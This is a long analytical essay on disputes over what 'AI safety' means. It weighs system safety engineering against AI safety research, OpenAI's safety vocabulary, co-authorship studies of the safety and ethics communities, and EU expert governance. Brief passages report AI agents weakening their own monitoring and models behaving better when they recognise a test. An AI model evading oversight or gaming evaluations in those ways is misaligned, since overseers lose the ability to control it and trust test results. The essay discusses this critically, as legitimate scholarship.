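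Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, objects that safety depends on how the model, the software, the operators and their instructions work together in a particular setting. Testing the model alone can measure its reliability, but Leveson considers confusing reliability with safety one of the most persistent mistakes in the field. Facial recognition can be accurate and still unsafe, because it can help somebody persecute the people it identifies. Reliability is also not always necessary for safety. An AI weather forecast can be wrong without endangering a flight, because fresh measurements correct it and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather.

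The same reasoning affects who is responsible for an accident. The *International AI Safety Report* warned that malfunctions could do serious harm even when users intended none. Dobbe replies that once developers know about a type of malfunction, they can foresee the harm, so they and whoever deploys the system have a duty to prevent it. A user without specialist knowledge can't be expected to spot the fault.

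Leveson also describes a "curse of flexibility". Software lacks the physical limits that steel and concrete place on builders, so developers keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what the program should do. Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case and concludes that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron. For many safety-critical tasks, Dobbe would prefer simpler systems that engineers can analyse.

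That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. If safety belongs to whole systems, a general-purpose model could be part of a safe system, just as an unreliable forecast can. But the argument does imply that nobody can declare the model safe in advance for every use. The *International AI Safety Report* had already acknowledged that technical methods had serious limitations and offered none of the quantitative guarantees available in other hazardous industries. It also identified a need for system safety approaches, though Dobbe points out that its executive summary did not mention them. The two sides therefore disagree less about the facts than about whether computer scientists should lead the work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* raises the same issue when it asks whether people who manage AI risks intervene at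 the right points, from data to policy, and call on the right experts.

### Borrowed terms

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute make the harsher accusation that AI companies and safety organisations practise "safety revisionism", keeping the engineers' terms but weakening their meanings. Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with military uses, where a mistake about safety can kill people.

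In the older practice they defend, a society first decides how much risk it will accept. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that nuclear power should expose people to no more risk than they accept in daily life, about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should measure the risk and leave the decision to others. Once the limit is set, engineers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. The limits can be precise; at the strictest of four standard levels, a protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

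The table compares three terms.

| Term | Established meaning | Meaning in AI, according to Khlaaf and Myers West |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Preventing a system from harming people, the environment or important assets | Making a model follow human intentions, or stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading |
| Safety case | Evidence that a system meets a risk limit for a stated use | A source of targets, or an argument that a model will not cause a catastrophe |
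| Red-teaming | A staged attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to intruders | Probing a model for harmful outputs |

Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to set a target, whereas an engineer would use one to show that a system has met a target someone else set. If a company both chooses the acceptable risk and argues that its product meets it, Starr's separation between experts and decision-makers disappears. Under other proposals, developers would argue that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", but the proposals don't define the phrase or give a probability.

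Khlaaf and Myers West also object to general tests of ability. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, and have no certificate for vehicles in general. Similarly, a model's score on a set of puzzles is poor evidence that an army can use the model to select targets. The loose use of "safety" can also harm engineers. US Vice-President J.D. Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, but that reliable power plants would help. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that power plants are reliable because engineers took safety seriously.

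Their complaint about the terms is well supported, since anyone can compare the companies' documents with the engineering standards. They are less convincing when they accuse AI safety organisations in general of using fears of existential risk and an arms race with China to speed up military adoption. That accusation may be fair when applied to companies that want defence contracts, but the Future of Life Institute used the same fears to call for a pause.

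The argument also reverses earlier boundary-work. In 2013 Yampolskiy claimed the prestige of safety engineering for AI safety and used it against moral philosophers. Khlaaf and Myers West now use it against AI safety researchers, whom they treat much as a profession treats unqualified practitioners. The engineers' advocates are not a neutral third party, either. In 2019 Dobbe wrote a report on AI and climate change with Meredith Whittaker for the AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf and Myers West work. Both critiques also share the ethics side's worries about corporate power.

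### Do general systems break the older methods?

AI safety researchers can answer that the older methods assume a machine's designers know what it is for and how it might fail. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the harms autonomous AI agents could cause have no analogue in traditional safety engineering. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) adds that harmful behaviour with a strategic structure, long a theoretical worry, has now appeared in deployed or nearly deployed models under stress. Unlike a faulty valve, a model that can recognise a test might behave better during it, and inspectors could then learn little from good results about how it behaves in use.

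Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, would apply a distinction from computer security to AI, reserving "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attacks. Their example is a message sent over a noisy line. The receiver can use a checksum, a short number computed from the message, to check whether noise has corrupted the message. But an intruder can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so protection against intruders requires cryptography and a secret key.

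Lin and colleagues class misaligned objectives as a safety problem because nobody intends them. But an AI agent that tried to get around its controls would resemble an intruder more than random noise. An engineer's estimate of how often parts fail at random is little help against an opponent that reacts to the safeguards. This supports the claim that AI safety needs new methods, but some of them may come from security specialists, who have long dealt with intelligent opponents.

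How far the older methods fail depends on which failures matter most. Tech Policy Press' *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* discusses a machine learning paper on two kinds of error: consistent errors, which a model would make if it were pursuing a wrong goal, and errors that vary unpredictably, which the paper calls a "hot mess". The paper predicts that unpredictable errors will dominate as AI systems take on harder tasks, and that AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. If so, people who have spent their careers preventing industrial accidents would seem the obvious experts to consult.

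Tech Policy Press takes the measurements seriously but disagrees that organisations should therefore concentrate on accidents. One reason to agree with Tech Policy Press is that the most common failure may not be the most damaging. A system that rarely pursues a wrong goal, but does so competently, could cause more harm than one that often blunders.

The OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring in 2026 fit both accounts. An AI safety researcher would see them as an early example of systems acting against oversight. A system safety engineer would also ask why the agents could change the monitoring at all, and who approved that design. These questions are useful whatever the agents were "trying" to do, and they may lead to a quicker remedy.

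Khlaaf and Myers West accept that AI systems' behaviour is hard to predict and that general-purpose training multiplies the ways they can fail. They conclude that armed forces shouldn't relax their standards to admit such systems. This is a strong answer, because showing that an old test fails doesn't provide a new one. As the *International AI Safety Report* conceded, AI safety researchers have no method that can give the assurances other industries expect. Until they have one, the argument that older methods don't work on general-purpose systems is at least as good a reason to keep those systems out of dangerous settings as to put AI safety researchers in charge.

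Some people are trying to combine the traditions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews research on safety cases for AI to build reusable templates for them. *The Factory-Gate Fallacy*, posted on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, makes an argument similar to Dobbe's. It describes safety as a relationship between a system and the world it runs in, and rejects the idea that a laboratory can finish making a model safe before releasing it.

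### How much should "AI safety" include?

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini want a definition that would admit all these groups. Under their Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Research on bias, privacy, misinformation and loss of control therefore qualifies. The definition excludes work that isn't mainly about harm, such as research on whether a company's power over people is legitimate or what justice requires for someone an AI system has already wronged.

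Many AI safety researchers would accept this definition, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field works with a narrower one. They quote the AI Alignment Forum's stated reason for existing, which is that misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. They also cite a 2021 research agenda by Hendrycks and others that emphasised "long-term and long-tail risks", and an introduction to the field by Sam Bowman that used "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably. Harding and Kirk-Giannini chose these prominent examples to illustrate a tendency and did not count how common it is.

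They have two main arguments against restricting the field to future catastrophes. First, the restriction separates problems with the same cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text it learned from. Second, the restriction rewards researchers for how they describe their work. If two teams ran similar experiments on an existing model, only the team that said its results would apply to more powerful systems would be doing AI safety. They also reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, since that would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power.

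They therefore recommend that research on social and catastrophic harms appear at the same conferences, that AI companies not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders support projects that never mention extinction. They also recommend that governments hear from both kinds of researcher.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the objection that work on catastrophes would suffer. They reply that such work would still get priority if it promised to prevent more harm than other work, though they suspect that it doesn't. But the two communities disagree about whether it does. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare the narrower fields with an imagined one in which people rank projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent, and such a field would do well almost by definition. Real funders would first have to estimate the probability of extinction, which they can't do using Harding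 and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety. The definition would still have a practical benefit, since researchers on bias would no longer have to prove a connection with extinction before getting a hearing.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reached a similar recommendation by counting papers. They worried that linking AI safety too closely to existential risk would exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about the field, and turn people who doubt the risk against safety measures in general. On 1 November 2023 they searched two scholarly databases for work containing a term for AI, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for some stage in a system's life. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After screening the abstracts and reading the full texts, they kept 383 papers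 that gave the need for safe AI as a motive and were not tied to one narrow application.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as images too corrupted for a classifier to recognise. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the few papers directly about existential risk. They conclude that AI safety is mostly a continuation of traditional work on safe technology.

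The method partly determined this result. Searching for "robust" brings in research on noisy data by people who may never have considered themselves AI safety researchers. As Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, the review also left out most preprints and all forum posts. The review is good evidence that a large, practical literature on safe AI exists, but not that the community known as AI safety produced it.

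Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see research on robustness as a link with traditional engineering, because engineers also want reliable parts. Dobbe's argument suggests reading the same papers differently, because a literature dominated by the reliability of models would confirm that the field has mistaken reliability for safety. Both readings fit the numbers, since the disagreement is over what safety is. In their later paper, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe arguments about who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics as boundary work.

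### The words OpenAI uses

AI companies also influence what the public thinks "safety" means. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) thought it "very problematic" that people assume "the AI labs have the best scientists" and so must know what they are talking about. Another suspected that AI safety researchers are prejudiced against traditional academic research, which is similar to the charge of insularity.

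In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) examined OpenAI's language from December 2015 to July 2025. They collected 424 articles from the company's website and 180 research publications, counted words connected with ethics and safety, and read the passages that mentioned ethics. The table gives their counts for the website.

| Word group | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
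|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Only 16 of the website articles (3.8 per cent) contained "ethics" or a related word, compared with 31 of the publications (17.2 per cent). Most of the uses were trivial. For example, the website article that used the word most announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included it. OpenAI labelled 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them used an ethics word in the text. Two of the three publications that mentioned ethics most had co-authors from outside the company, so academic partners may have introduced the vocabulary.

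Wilfley and colleagues argue that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety, and that this gives more authority to technical and compliance staff than to social scientists or the people AI affects. It's hard to dispute that the term "ethics" never caught on at OpenAI, but they infer the effect on authority from word use. The study doesn't examine whom OpenAI hired or whose advice it followed, and it doesn't compare OpenAI with another company.

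Word counts can also mislead. "Policy" appeared 143 times on the website in 2017, mostly because in reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. Some of the mentions of safety in 2019 came from the name of a software package, Safety Gym. The counts are also not adjusted for how much OpenAI published each year, so part of the rise after 2022 may be due to more publishing. That can't explain the gap between safety words and ethics words, however, since both were counted on the same pages, and in 2024 safety words appeared almost a hundred times as often.

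Wilfley and colleagues also accuse OpenAI of ethics-washing, or using ethics to protect its reputation. This charge is hard to reconcile with their finding that the company hardly used the word "ethics". If OpenAI was protecting its reputation in this way, it was doing so with talk of safety, which is closer to what Khlaaf and Myers West allege.

### A space between fields

Thieser, LaViolette and Eyal (2026) argue that the contradictions and ambiguities of AI safety are productive, whereas all sides in these disputes treat the term's vagueness as a fault that somebody should correct. Their paper, *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, presented at a sociology conference in August 2026, describes AI safety as a "space between fields", where universities, AI firms, non-profits and governments collaborate and exchange capital, which for sociologists generally includes credentials and reputation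 as well as money. On this account, the field's contradictions and ambiguities needn't be signs of immaturity or deception.

Thieser, LaViolette and Eyal combine three studies. They analyse how selected technical experiments make speculative risks from rogue AI tangible, for instance by stress-testing a model or by producing a single case that shows a behaviour is possible (an existence proof). They map who works with whom and find that researchers with mixed credentials connect universities to companies. Finally, they examine job advertisements to learn how organisations describe a suitable candidate for such poorly defined work.

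Ahmed and her co-authors, in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, emphasise the ideas and practices that the community shares. Thieser, LaViolette and Eyal look instead at people who link different institutions. The accounts are compatible, since these people may also share the community's ideas and practices.

Other scholars of science claim a say in what AI safety research should do. In *Mapping public values in AI safety research*, O'Donovan, Stilgoe and colleagues compare the field's direction with what societies need.

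Wang's description of safety as a boundary object and the idea of a space between fields both suggest that vagueness can help people cooperate. The term "safety case" complicates this view. A researcher and a company can use the term loosely and still learn from each other, but a military official who takes it in the engineers' sense may approve a weapon that nobody has shown to be safe.

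## How separate are the two research communities?

Two teams have tried to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics are. Roytburg and Miller looked at who writes papers with whom, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at whether papers in one field discuss the other. Both found a wide gap, but part of it comes from how they sorted authors and papers.

### Sorting papers by their vocabulary

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 in the proceedings of twelve conferences. Four cover AI and machine learning in general, and five cover language processing. The other three are FAccT, AIES and a small conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

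Roytburg and Miller searched for relevant papers using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords taken from survey articles. The safety list includes "reward hacking", "jailbreaking" and "existential risk", and the ethics list includes "algorithmic bias", "predictive policing" and "hate speech". The search found 11,831 papers that matched at least one keyword. But when they tested the keywords on 225 papers whose subject they already knew, the false-positive rate was 41 per cent for safety and 56 per cent for ethics. They therefore used a Google language model to screen the titles and abstracts and remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

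They then scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the number of keywords it matched from both lists. A score of 1 meant a paper was pure safety, 0 meant it was pure ethics, and anything in between meant it was mixed. The pure safety and pure ethics papers were almost equal in number, and only 609 papers (9.5 per cent) were mixed. Authors got a score in the same way, from all their papers together.

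The language model removed irrelevant papers, but the labels still depended on the keywords. The safety list contains some very general words, such as "testing" and "validation", so a study of biased hiring software could count as mixed just for mentioning validation. A "pure" paper uses no word from the other list, which is little evidence of what its authors read or care about.

### Who writes with whom

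Roytburg and Miller studied a co-authorship network, in which a link joins two people who have written a paper together. They left out anyone with only one paper in their collection, which reduced 20,690 authors to 4,564. Among those who remained, 83.1 per cent of links joined researchers from the same field, a share known as homophily. With two groups of roughly equal size, random pairing would give about 50 per cent, so researchers favour co-authors from their own field.

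They also calculated homophily for each field. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent were to another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2 per cent. Both are lower than the overall figure because a link between the fields is counted in each field's calculation but only once in the overall one.

These three percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 links between the fields. That puts 491 of 591 links within a field, or 83.1 per cent, which is exactly the overall figure. The calculation therefore includes only links among safety and ethics researchers and leaves out mixed authors, who made up 51 per cent of the total (2,328 of 4,564).

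Roytburg and Miller must have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. If they left them out, the 83.1 per cent figure describes fewer than half the network's authors and omits those most likely to work across the divide. If they assigned them to sides, many of the researchers they describe as exclusively focused on one field had used the vocabulary of both. Either way, the figure overstates how separate the two groups are.

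The 51 per cent is also too high an estimate of the share of researchers who work in both fields. Somebody with ten safety papers counts as mixed after using one ethics keyword once, so people with more papers are more likely to be counted as mixed. Among authors with a single paper, only about 9 per cent were mixed. The true share of people with a serious interest in both fields probably lies between these figures, but keywords can't determine it.

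The separation looks weaker in a network of papers, where two papers are linked if they share an author. Homophily falls to 71.2 per cent in this network. More than half of the links involving a safety paper led to an ethics paper, though about three-quarters would have done so if papers were linked at random.

Roytburg and Miller show that the homophily they measured isn't due to chance, but they don't compare it with other fields, so it may not be unusual. Specialists usually write with others in their specialty, and researchers on computer vision and on language processing might be just as separate without anyone calling it a schism.

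### What chance would produce

To rule out chance, Roytburg and Miller used two null models, which are randomised versions of the network. One keeps every link in place and shuffles the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors. If a result persists after the shuffling, it comes from the shape of the network, not from the division between the two fields. The other keeps each author's number of co-authors but changes who they are, to test whether the result follows from some people having many collaborators. They ran each model 1,000 times and counted how often it produced a more extreme result than the real network.

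They applied both models to their claim that a few people hold the two fields together. They took pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, found the shortest chain of co-authors connecting each pair, and counted how many of these chains passed through the authors with the most links.

| Share of cross-field chains passing through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
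|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The 58.0 per cent sounds like evidence of a narrow bridge between two camps. But when the labels mean nothing, the same small group still carries 52.9 per cent of the chains. Only about five percentage points of the concentration are specific to the divide between safety and ethics. The rest arises because research groups in general depend on a few well-connected people to link them, which is also why the rewired network, where those groups no longer exist, has a much lower figure. (The paper's abstract attributes the result for the top 5 per cent to papers, but the calculation concerns authors.)

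*What holds AI safety together?*, a much smaller study posted on a forum by social science doctoral students, found the same dependence inside AI safety. It maps co-authorship across 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Fewer than a tenth of the authors had more than one affiliation, but they made up over 60 per cent of the quarter who did most to connect the others. The students chose the papers by hand from reading lists and forums, and readers complained that they had missed many, so the exact figures may change. Still, a field can depend on a few people to connect it even when there is no rival community.

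Roytburg and Miller also tested how fragile the connection between the fields was by deleting the authors with the most links. After 100 deletions, the share of chains passing through the top 1 per cent fell to zero. They take this as a sign of extreme fragility, but the same happened in both null models, probably because the deletions had removed the entire top 1 per cent. The rise in homophily from 83.1 to 90.7 per cent after 400 deletions is better evidence, and suggests that well-connected authors cross between the fields more than others.

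The last test counted the pairs of authors linked by a chain of co-authorships of a given length. A co-author is one step away, and a co-author's co-author is two.

| Maximum steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of cross-field pairs were connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when the field labels were shuffled. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the divide lengthens the route from one field to the other. But pairs of ethics researchers were even less likely to be connected within five steps than cross-field pairs. At seven steps, cross-field pairs were only one percentage point below the average for pairs within a field, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The results in the table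 fit a fairly close-knit safety community and a looser ethics community, with some extra distance between them, better than they fit two sealed groups.

This evidence covers only co-authorship of conference papers. It leaves out journals and preprints, where many safety researchers publish, and it misses researchers who read and cite each other but don't write together.

### Four modes of engagement

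Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined whether researchers in each field discuss the other in print. Their ethics collection contains all 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES between 2018 and July 2025. AI safety has no equivalent conference, so they took their earlier collection of peer-reviewed safety papers and added work, including preprints, from individual researchers and 35 laboratories, for a total of 1,780 papers.

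They distinguish four modes in which a researcher can treat the other field:

- Radical confrontation is an active attempt to discredit the other side.
- Disengagement is a refusal to deal with the substance of the disagreement.
- Compartmentalised coexistence means sharing conferences or committees while pursuing separate agendas.
- Critical bridging means stating the disagreements openly while looking for problems to work on together.

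They assigned papers to modes by scoring each one from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, and integration measures how far it combines the concerns of both. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high. A confrontational paper is high only on engagement, a coexisting paper is high only on integration, a bridging paper is high on both, and a disengaged paper is low on both.

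Nineteen papers had no full text online, which left 3,536. The table gives the results, with paper counts calculated from the published percentages where necessary.

| Mode | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | 26 (1.48%) | 6 (0.34%) | 32 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | 24 (1.36%) | 48 (2.71%) | 72 |
| Critical bridging | 21 (1.19%) | 38 (2.14%) | 59 |
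| Disengagement | about 1,690 (96.0%) | about 1,680 (94.8%) | 3,373 |

An ethics paper was more than four times as likely as a safety paper to attack the other field, but only 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers did so. Even among the ethics papers that mentioned AI safety, only 5.5 per cent were confrontational. Safety papers were more likely to mention the other field (40 per cent, against 25 per cent of ethics papers) and about twice as likely to fall into the coexisting and bridging modes.

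The imbalance may partly reflect the kinds of papers each field publishes. FAccT and AIES publish law and social science, where criticising another group's assumptions is a normal contribution. A machine learning paper usually reports a method and its results, so its author may have no reason to mention a rival community, whatever they think of it.

The study placed 95.4 per cent of papers in the disengaged mode, but ordinary specialisation could explain most of that figure. Although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a "deliberate refusal", their scoring can't detect refusal. A paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest score for engagement, even if it studies a topic the other field also studies. A paper on classifying blurred photographs can therefore count as disengaged from AI ethics just because it covers a different subject. About a fifth of the disengaged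 papers dealt with robustness and resistance to attack, a subject that none of the confrontational or bridging papers addressed.

The coexisting mode has a similar problem. Its description says that researchers only appear united and don't integrate their work, but a paper needs a high integration score to qualify, meaning it must explicitly connect the two fields' concerns. Some of the 72 papers in this mode may therefore have done more to join the fields than its name suggests.

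The papers that did address the other field had a good deal in common. In each field, about three-quarters of them discussed what evidence should be needed to accept a claim that a system is safe. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recorded 1,254 positions that these papers took on particular risks and remedies, and only about 17 were outright rejections, though a language model did this coding and nobody checked it independently. The two fields engaged with each other most directly on value alignment. Bridging papers might use a safety technique to build particular moral values into a system, while confrontational papers questioned whether anyone could combine conflicting values into a single target.

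The wording of the two collections has also become more alike over time, mainly because safety papers have come to read more like ethics papers. Their subjects may be converging, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers in both fields now write with the help of AI, which may be making all scientific prose sound the same.

### A language model as judge

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to score more than 3,500 papers. The model gave each paper two scores, with quotations and a short explanation. The two researchers then scored 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rare modes, and 100 chosen at random from the disengaged ones.

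They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck. Two judges who give nearly every paper a 1 will agree most of the time without exercising any judgement. Kappa takes the agreement above what chance would produce and divides it by the most there could have been, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. (Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 between the two people who checked their filter, but they agreed on 111 of 120 papers, which is 92.5 per cent, so that figure appears to be the uncorrected rate.)

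Kappa was modest at first, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then read the model's explanations wherever the scores differed and changed their own score if they found the explanation convincing. Kappa then rose to 0.68 and 0.62, and the final number of papers in the rare modes was 163.

Experiments on other tasks suggest caution about that rise. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to label passages from community conversations by theme, and showed some of them a language model's suggestions. Those people were no faster but felt more confident, and they adopted the suggestions so often that the overall pattern of labels changed. Grading the model against the resulting labels raised its measured performance. Experts seem to be influenced too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators agreed with a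 model 43.9 per cent of the time when they worked alone and 71.5 per cent when they could see its suggestions.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sensibly scored the papers before they consulted the model's explanations, and they published the figures from before and after. Some of their later changes to the scores were probably corrections, since an explanation can point to a passage that a tired reader has missed. But only the lower, initial figures measure independent agreement, because the higher ones also depend on how persuasive they found the explanations.

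The check was also much better at finding papers wrongly placed in the rare modes than papers wrongly left out of them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed every paper in the rare modes but only 100 of the roughly 3,360 that the model had classified as disengaged. Even if all 100 were classified correctly, the error rate among the rest could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent. That would mean they missed about 100 rare-mode papers, compared with the 163 they found. The finding that most papers ignore the other field would still hold, but the count of 32 confrontational papers might be wrong.

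### Where the quarrel takes place

Research papers are also a poor place to look for boundary-work. Gieryn described it as a style of "public science", and his evidence included lectures, popular writings and a policy report. A reader of only Tyndall's technical papers would probably have learned little about his campaign against the clergy.

The dispute over AI follows the same pattern. In a newspaper, Crawford called superintelligence a distraction; on television, Hinton ranked his concerns above Gebru's; and in an online post, Christiano separated alignment from chatbot politics. *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) draws heavily on the press, personal blogs and social media to document the quarrel. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their collection may miss what happens on social media and on forums such as LessWrong. Conference reviewers may also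 ask authors to remove sneers that would be popular online.

The scoring would miss some boundary-work even when it appears in a paper. A researcher who defines AI safety as covering only catastrophic risks has excluded fairness from the field, but the paper counts as disengaged if it never mentions AI ethics. Excluding a topic by definition is closer to Gieryn's concept of boundary-work than open abuse is, and nobody has counted how often it happens.

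Public statements reported in the press probably overstate the conflict that papers probably understate, because a journalist can make a story out of two experts who despise each other but not out of two who work on separate problems. Bristow and her colleagues argue that the division into two camps is inaccurate in many ways and that goodwill between them is widespread. They worry that people who agree with the other side keep quiet because they believe they are the only ones. If so, a few outspoken people could make the communities seem far more hostile than they are. No one has yet measured the conflict in papers and in the press in the same way.

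### Money, presence and access

Researchers can explain some of what the counts leave out. *Studying People to Study AI*, from August 2026, reports a survey of 93 experts and interviews with 17 of them. The main question was why people who study the harms of AI so rarely collect data from people, but the answers also bear on the divide between safety and ethics. The respondents were 32 technical researchers, 26 who took a sociotechnical approach, 25 who worked on governance and 10 who worked on philosophical or other normative questions. More than nine in ten lived in North America or Europe.

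Most of the 93 people in the sample came from the 2026 conference of IASEAI, the association for safe and ethical AI. This makes the sample unusually friendly to cooperation, since people hostile to the other community would be unlikely to attend. It may also help explain why 77 of them identified with more than one research area. Those areas don't match the two camps, because a technical researcher may work on fairness and a governance researcher may work on extinction risk.

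With that caution, the survey found little disagreement among technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers about the severity of four scenarios, including the erosion of people's skills, biased decisions and human extinction. Participants considered biased decisions and extinction the greater risks, and biased decisions the more imminent of the two.

The groups differed more in how they worked. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than sociotechnical and governance researchers did, and they saw less advantage in studies of human participants than sociotechnical researchers did. The interviewees gave some good reasons for these doubts, including badly controlled experiments and models that change before a study is finished, but they also admitted that they were unfamiliar with interviews and fieldwork.

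Several interviewees thought the two communities shared the same goals and said the obstacle was access to people and knowledge. A philosopher in Europe said it was hard to connect specialists in human-centred AI with the people who wanted their help. The IASEAI conference was set up partly to make such connections. But a senior governance researcher felt that it still leaned towards safety, because "the safety groups have money and presence", and a sociotechnical researcher said that the attempt to bridge the two communities "didn't quite work this year". These are the impressions of two people, and the survey didn't compare the two communities' budgets.

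The interviews give some idea of the cost of changing methods. One participant estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had designed a study of how people interact with AI, which they estimated would cost $300,000, but couldn't run it after losing a grant. In the survey, lack of time was the most serious obstacle to research with human participants, followed by lack of money.

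Junior researchers also depend on supervisors who may not value the other kind of work. One technical researcher, a woman in a theoretical group, avoided studies with human participants because she expected colleagues to dismiss such studies as women's research. A doctoral student whose adviser cared mainly about benchmarks and AGI planned to fit social questions into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. A study based on keywords or co-authors might well count that student as a member of only one field.

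## Whose expertise have governments relied on?

In Abbott's theory, an occupation gains jurisdiction only if legislators, officials and the public accept its claim. Governments have accepted different claims to expertise on AI at different times. The European Union first turned to ethics experts. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023 and have steered them towards national security since 2025.

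### Ethics experts in Brussels

In the late 2010s the EU took advice from the European Group on Ethics and the High-Level Expert Group on AI. Their members offered to work out what European values required of the technology, and in April 2019 the EU published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI".

The journalistic investigation *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* examined how independent the High-Level group's experts were from industry. Members appointed as individuals had to act in the public interest and have no conflicts of interest. Google funded a post that one of them, Andrea Renda, held at the College of Europe, but Renda said the company had played no part in choosing him and had never interfered with his work. Another member, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, said he worked with full academic freedom.

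Even without such ties, the ethicists may have served the EU's purposes. Frahm and Schiølin (2023), in *Toward an 'Ever Closer Union'*, argue that AI ethics helped to justify concentrating power over AI in EU institutions, and that the EU, which had consulted the ethicists, benefited most from their authority.

General principles also left most practical questions open, so experts in each industry negotiated over how to apply them. In *Solving AI ethics?*, Gamerdinger and Willers (2025) used interviews and internal documents to follow these negotiations in insurance, where the interested parties disagreed. One professional group could claim both technical and ethical expertise, and the way the EU had organised the process allowed it to "solve" AI ethics for the industry. In doing so, its members strengthened their own position within insurance. Gamerdinger and Willers call this "instrumentalization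 from below" because a profession, rather than a politician looking for political cover, put ethics to use.

In Abbott's terms, the ethicists won public recognition while the industry's own professionals got the work. Other sectors may have settled the matter differently, but this case shows that "ethics expertise" is as open to competing claims as "safety" is.

Ethics researchers may have had more success with the EU's AI Act. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) write in *The Stories We Govern By* that critical research on AI's present harms informed the Act, which they describe as aimed more at those harms than at speculative future ones. They mention this as background to a study of three manifestos and do not trace who persuaded the legislators. They also cite an analysis of 302 responses to the draft Act. It found that groups described the problem differently and disagreed with lawmakers about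 what sort of oversight AI needed.

A text from the Geneva Graduate Institute raises a more basic objection to relying on ethicists at all. It points out that society often has no agreed moral framework for a new technology, and that policymakers can avoid a democratic debate about which one to adopt by treating the choice as a question for experts. The text proposes involving the people most directly affected, such as patients and factory workers. The same objection applies to safety experts whenever they go beyond estimating a risk and decide how much of it is acceptable.

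### The Bletchley summit

How experts describe a problem affects who looks qualified to solve it. The political scientist Hendrik Schopmans studied these frames in a 2022 paper, *From Coded Bias to Existential Threat*. If AI is mainly a source of bias, governments need people who can find discrimination in hiring or policing; if it is mainly a threat to human survival, they need people who understand how advanced systems might escape control. Schopmans's conference abstract *The Limits of Authoritative Knowledge* places AI among the "future objects" of international politics. Choosing advisers on such objects is especially difficult because nobody has a record of dealing with superintelligent machines, whereas an expert on piracy can point to past attacks.

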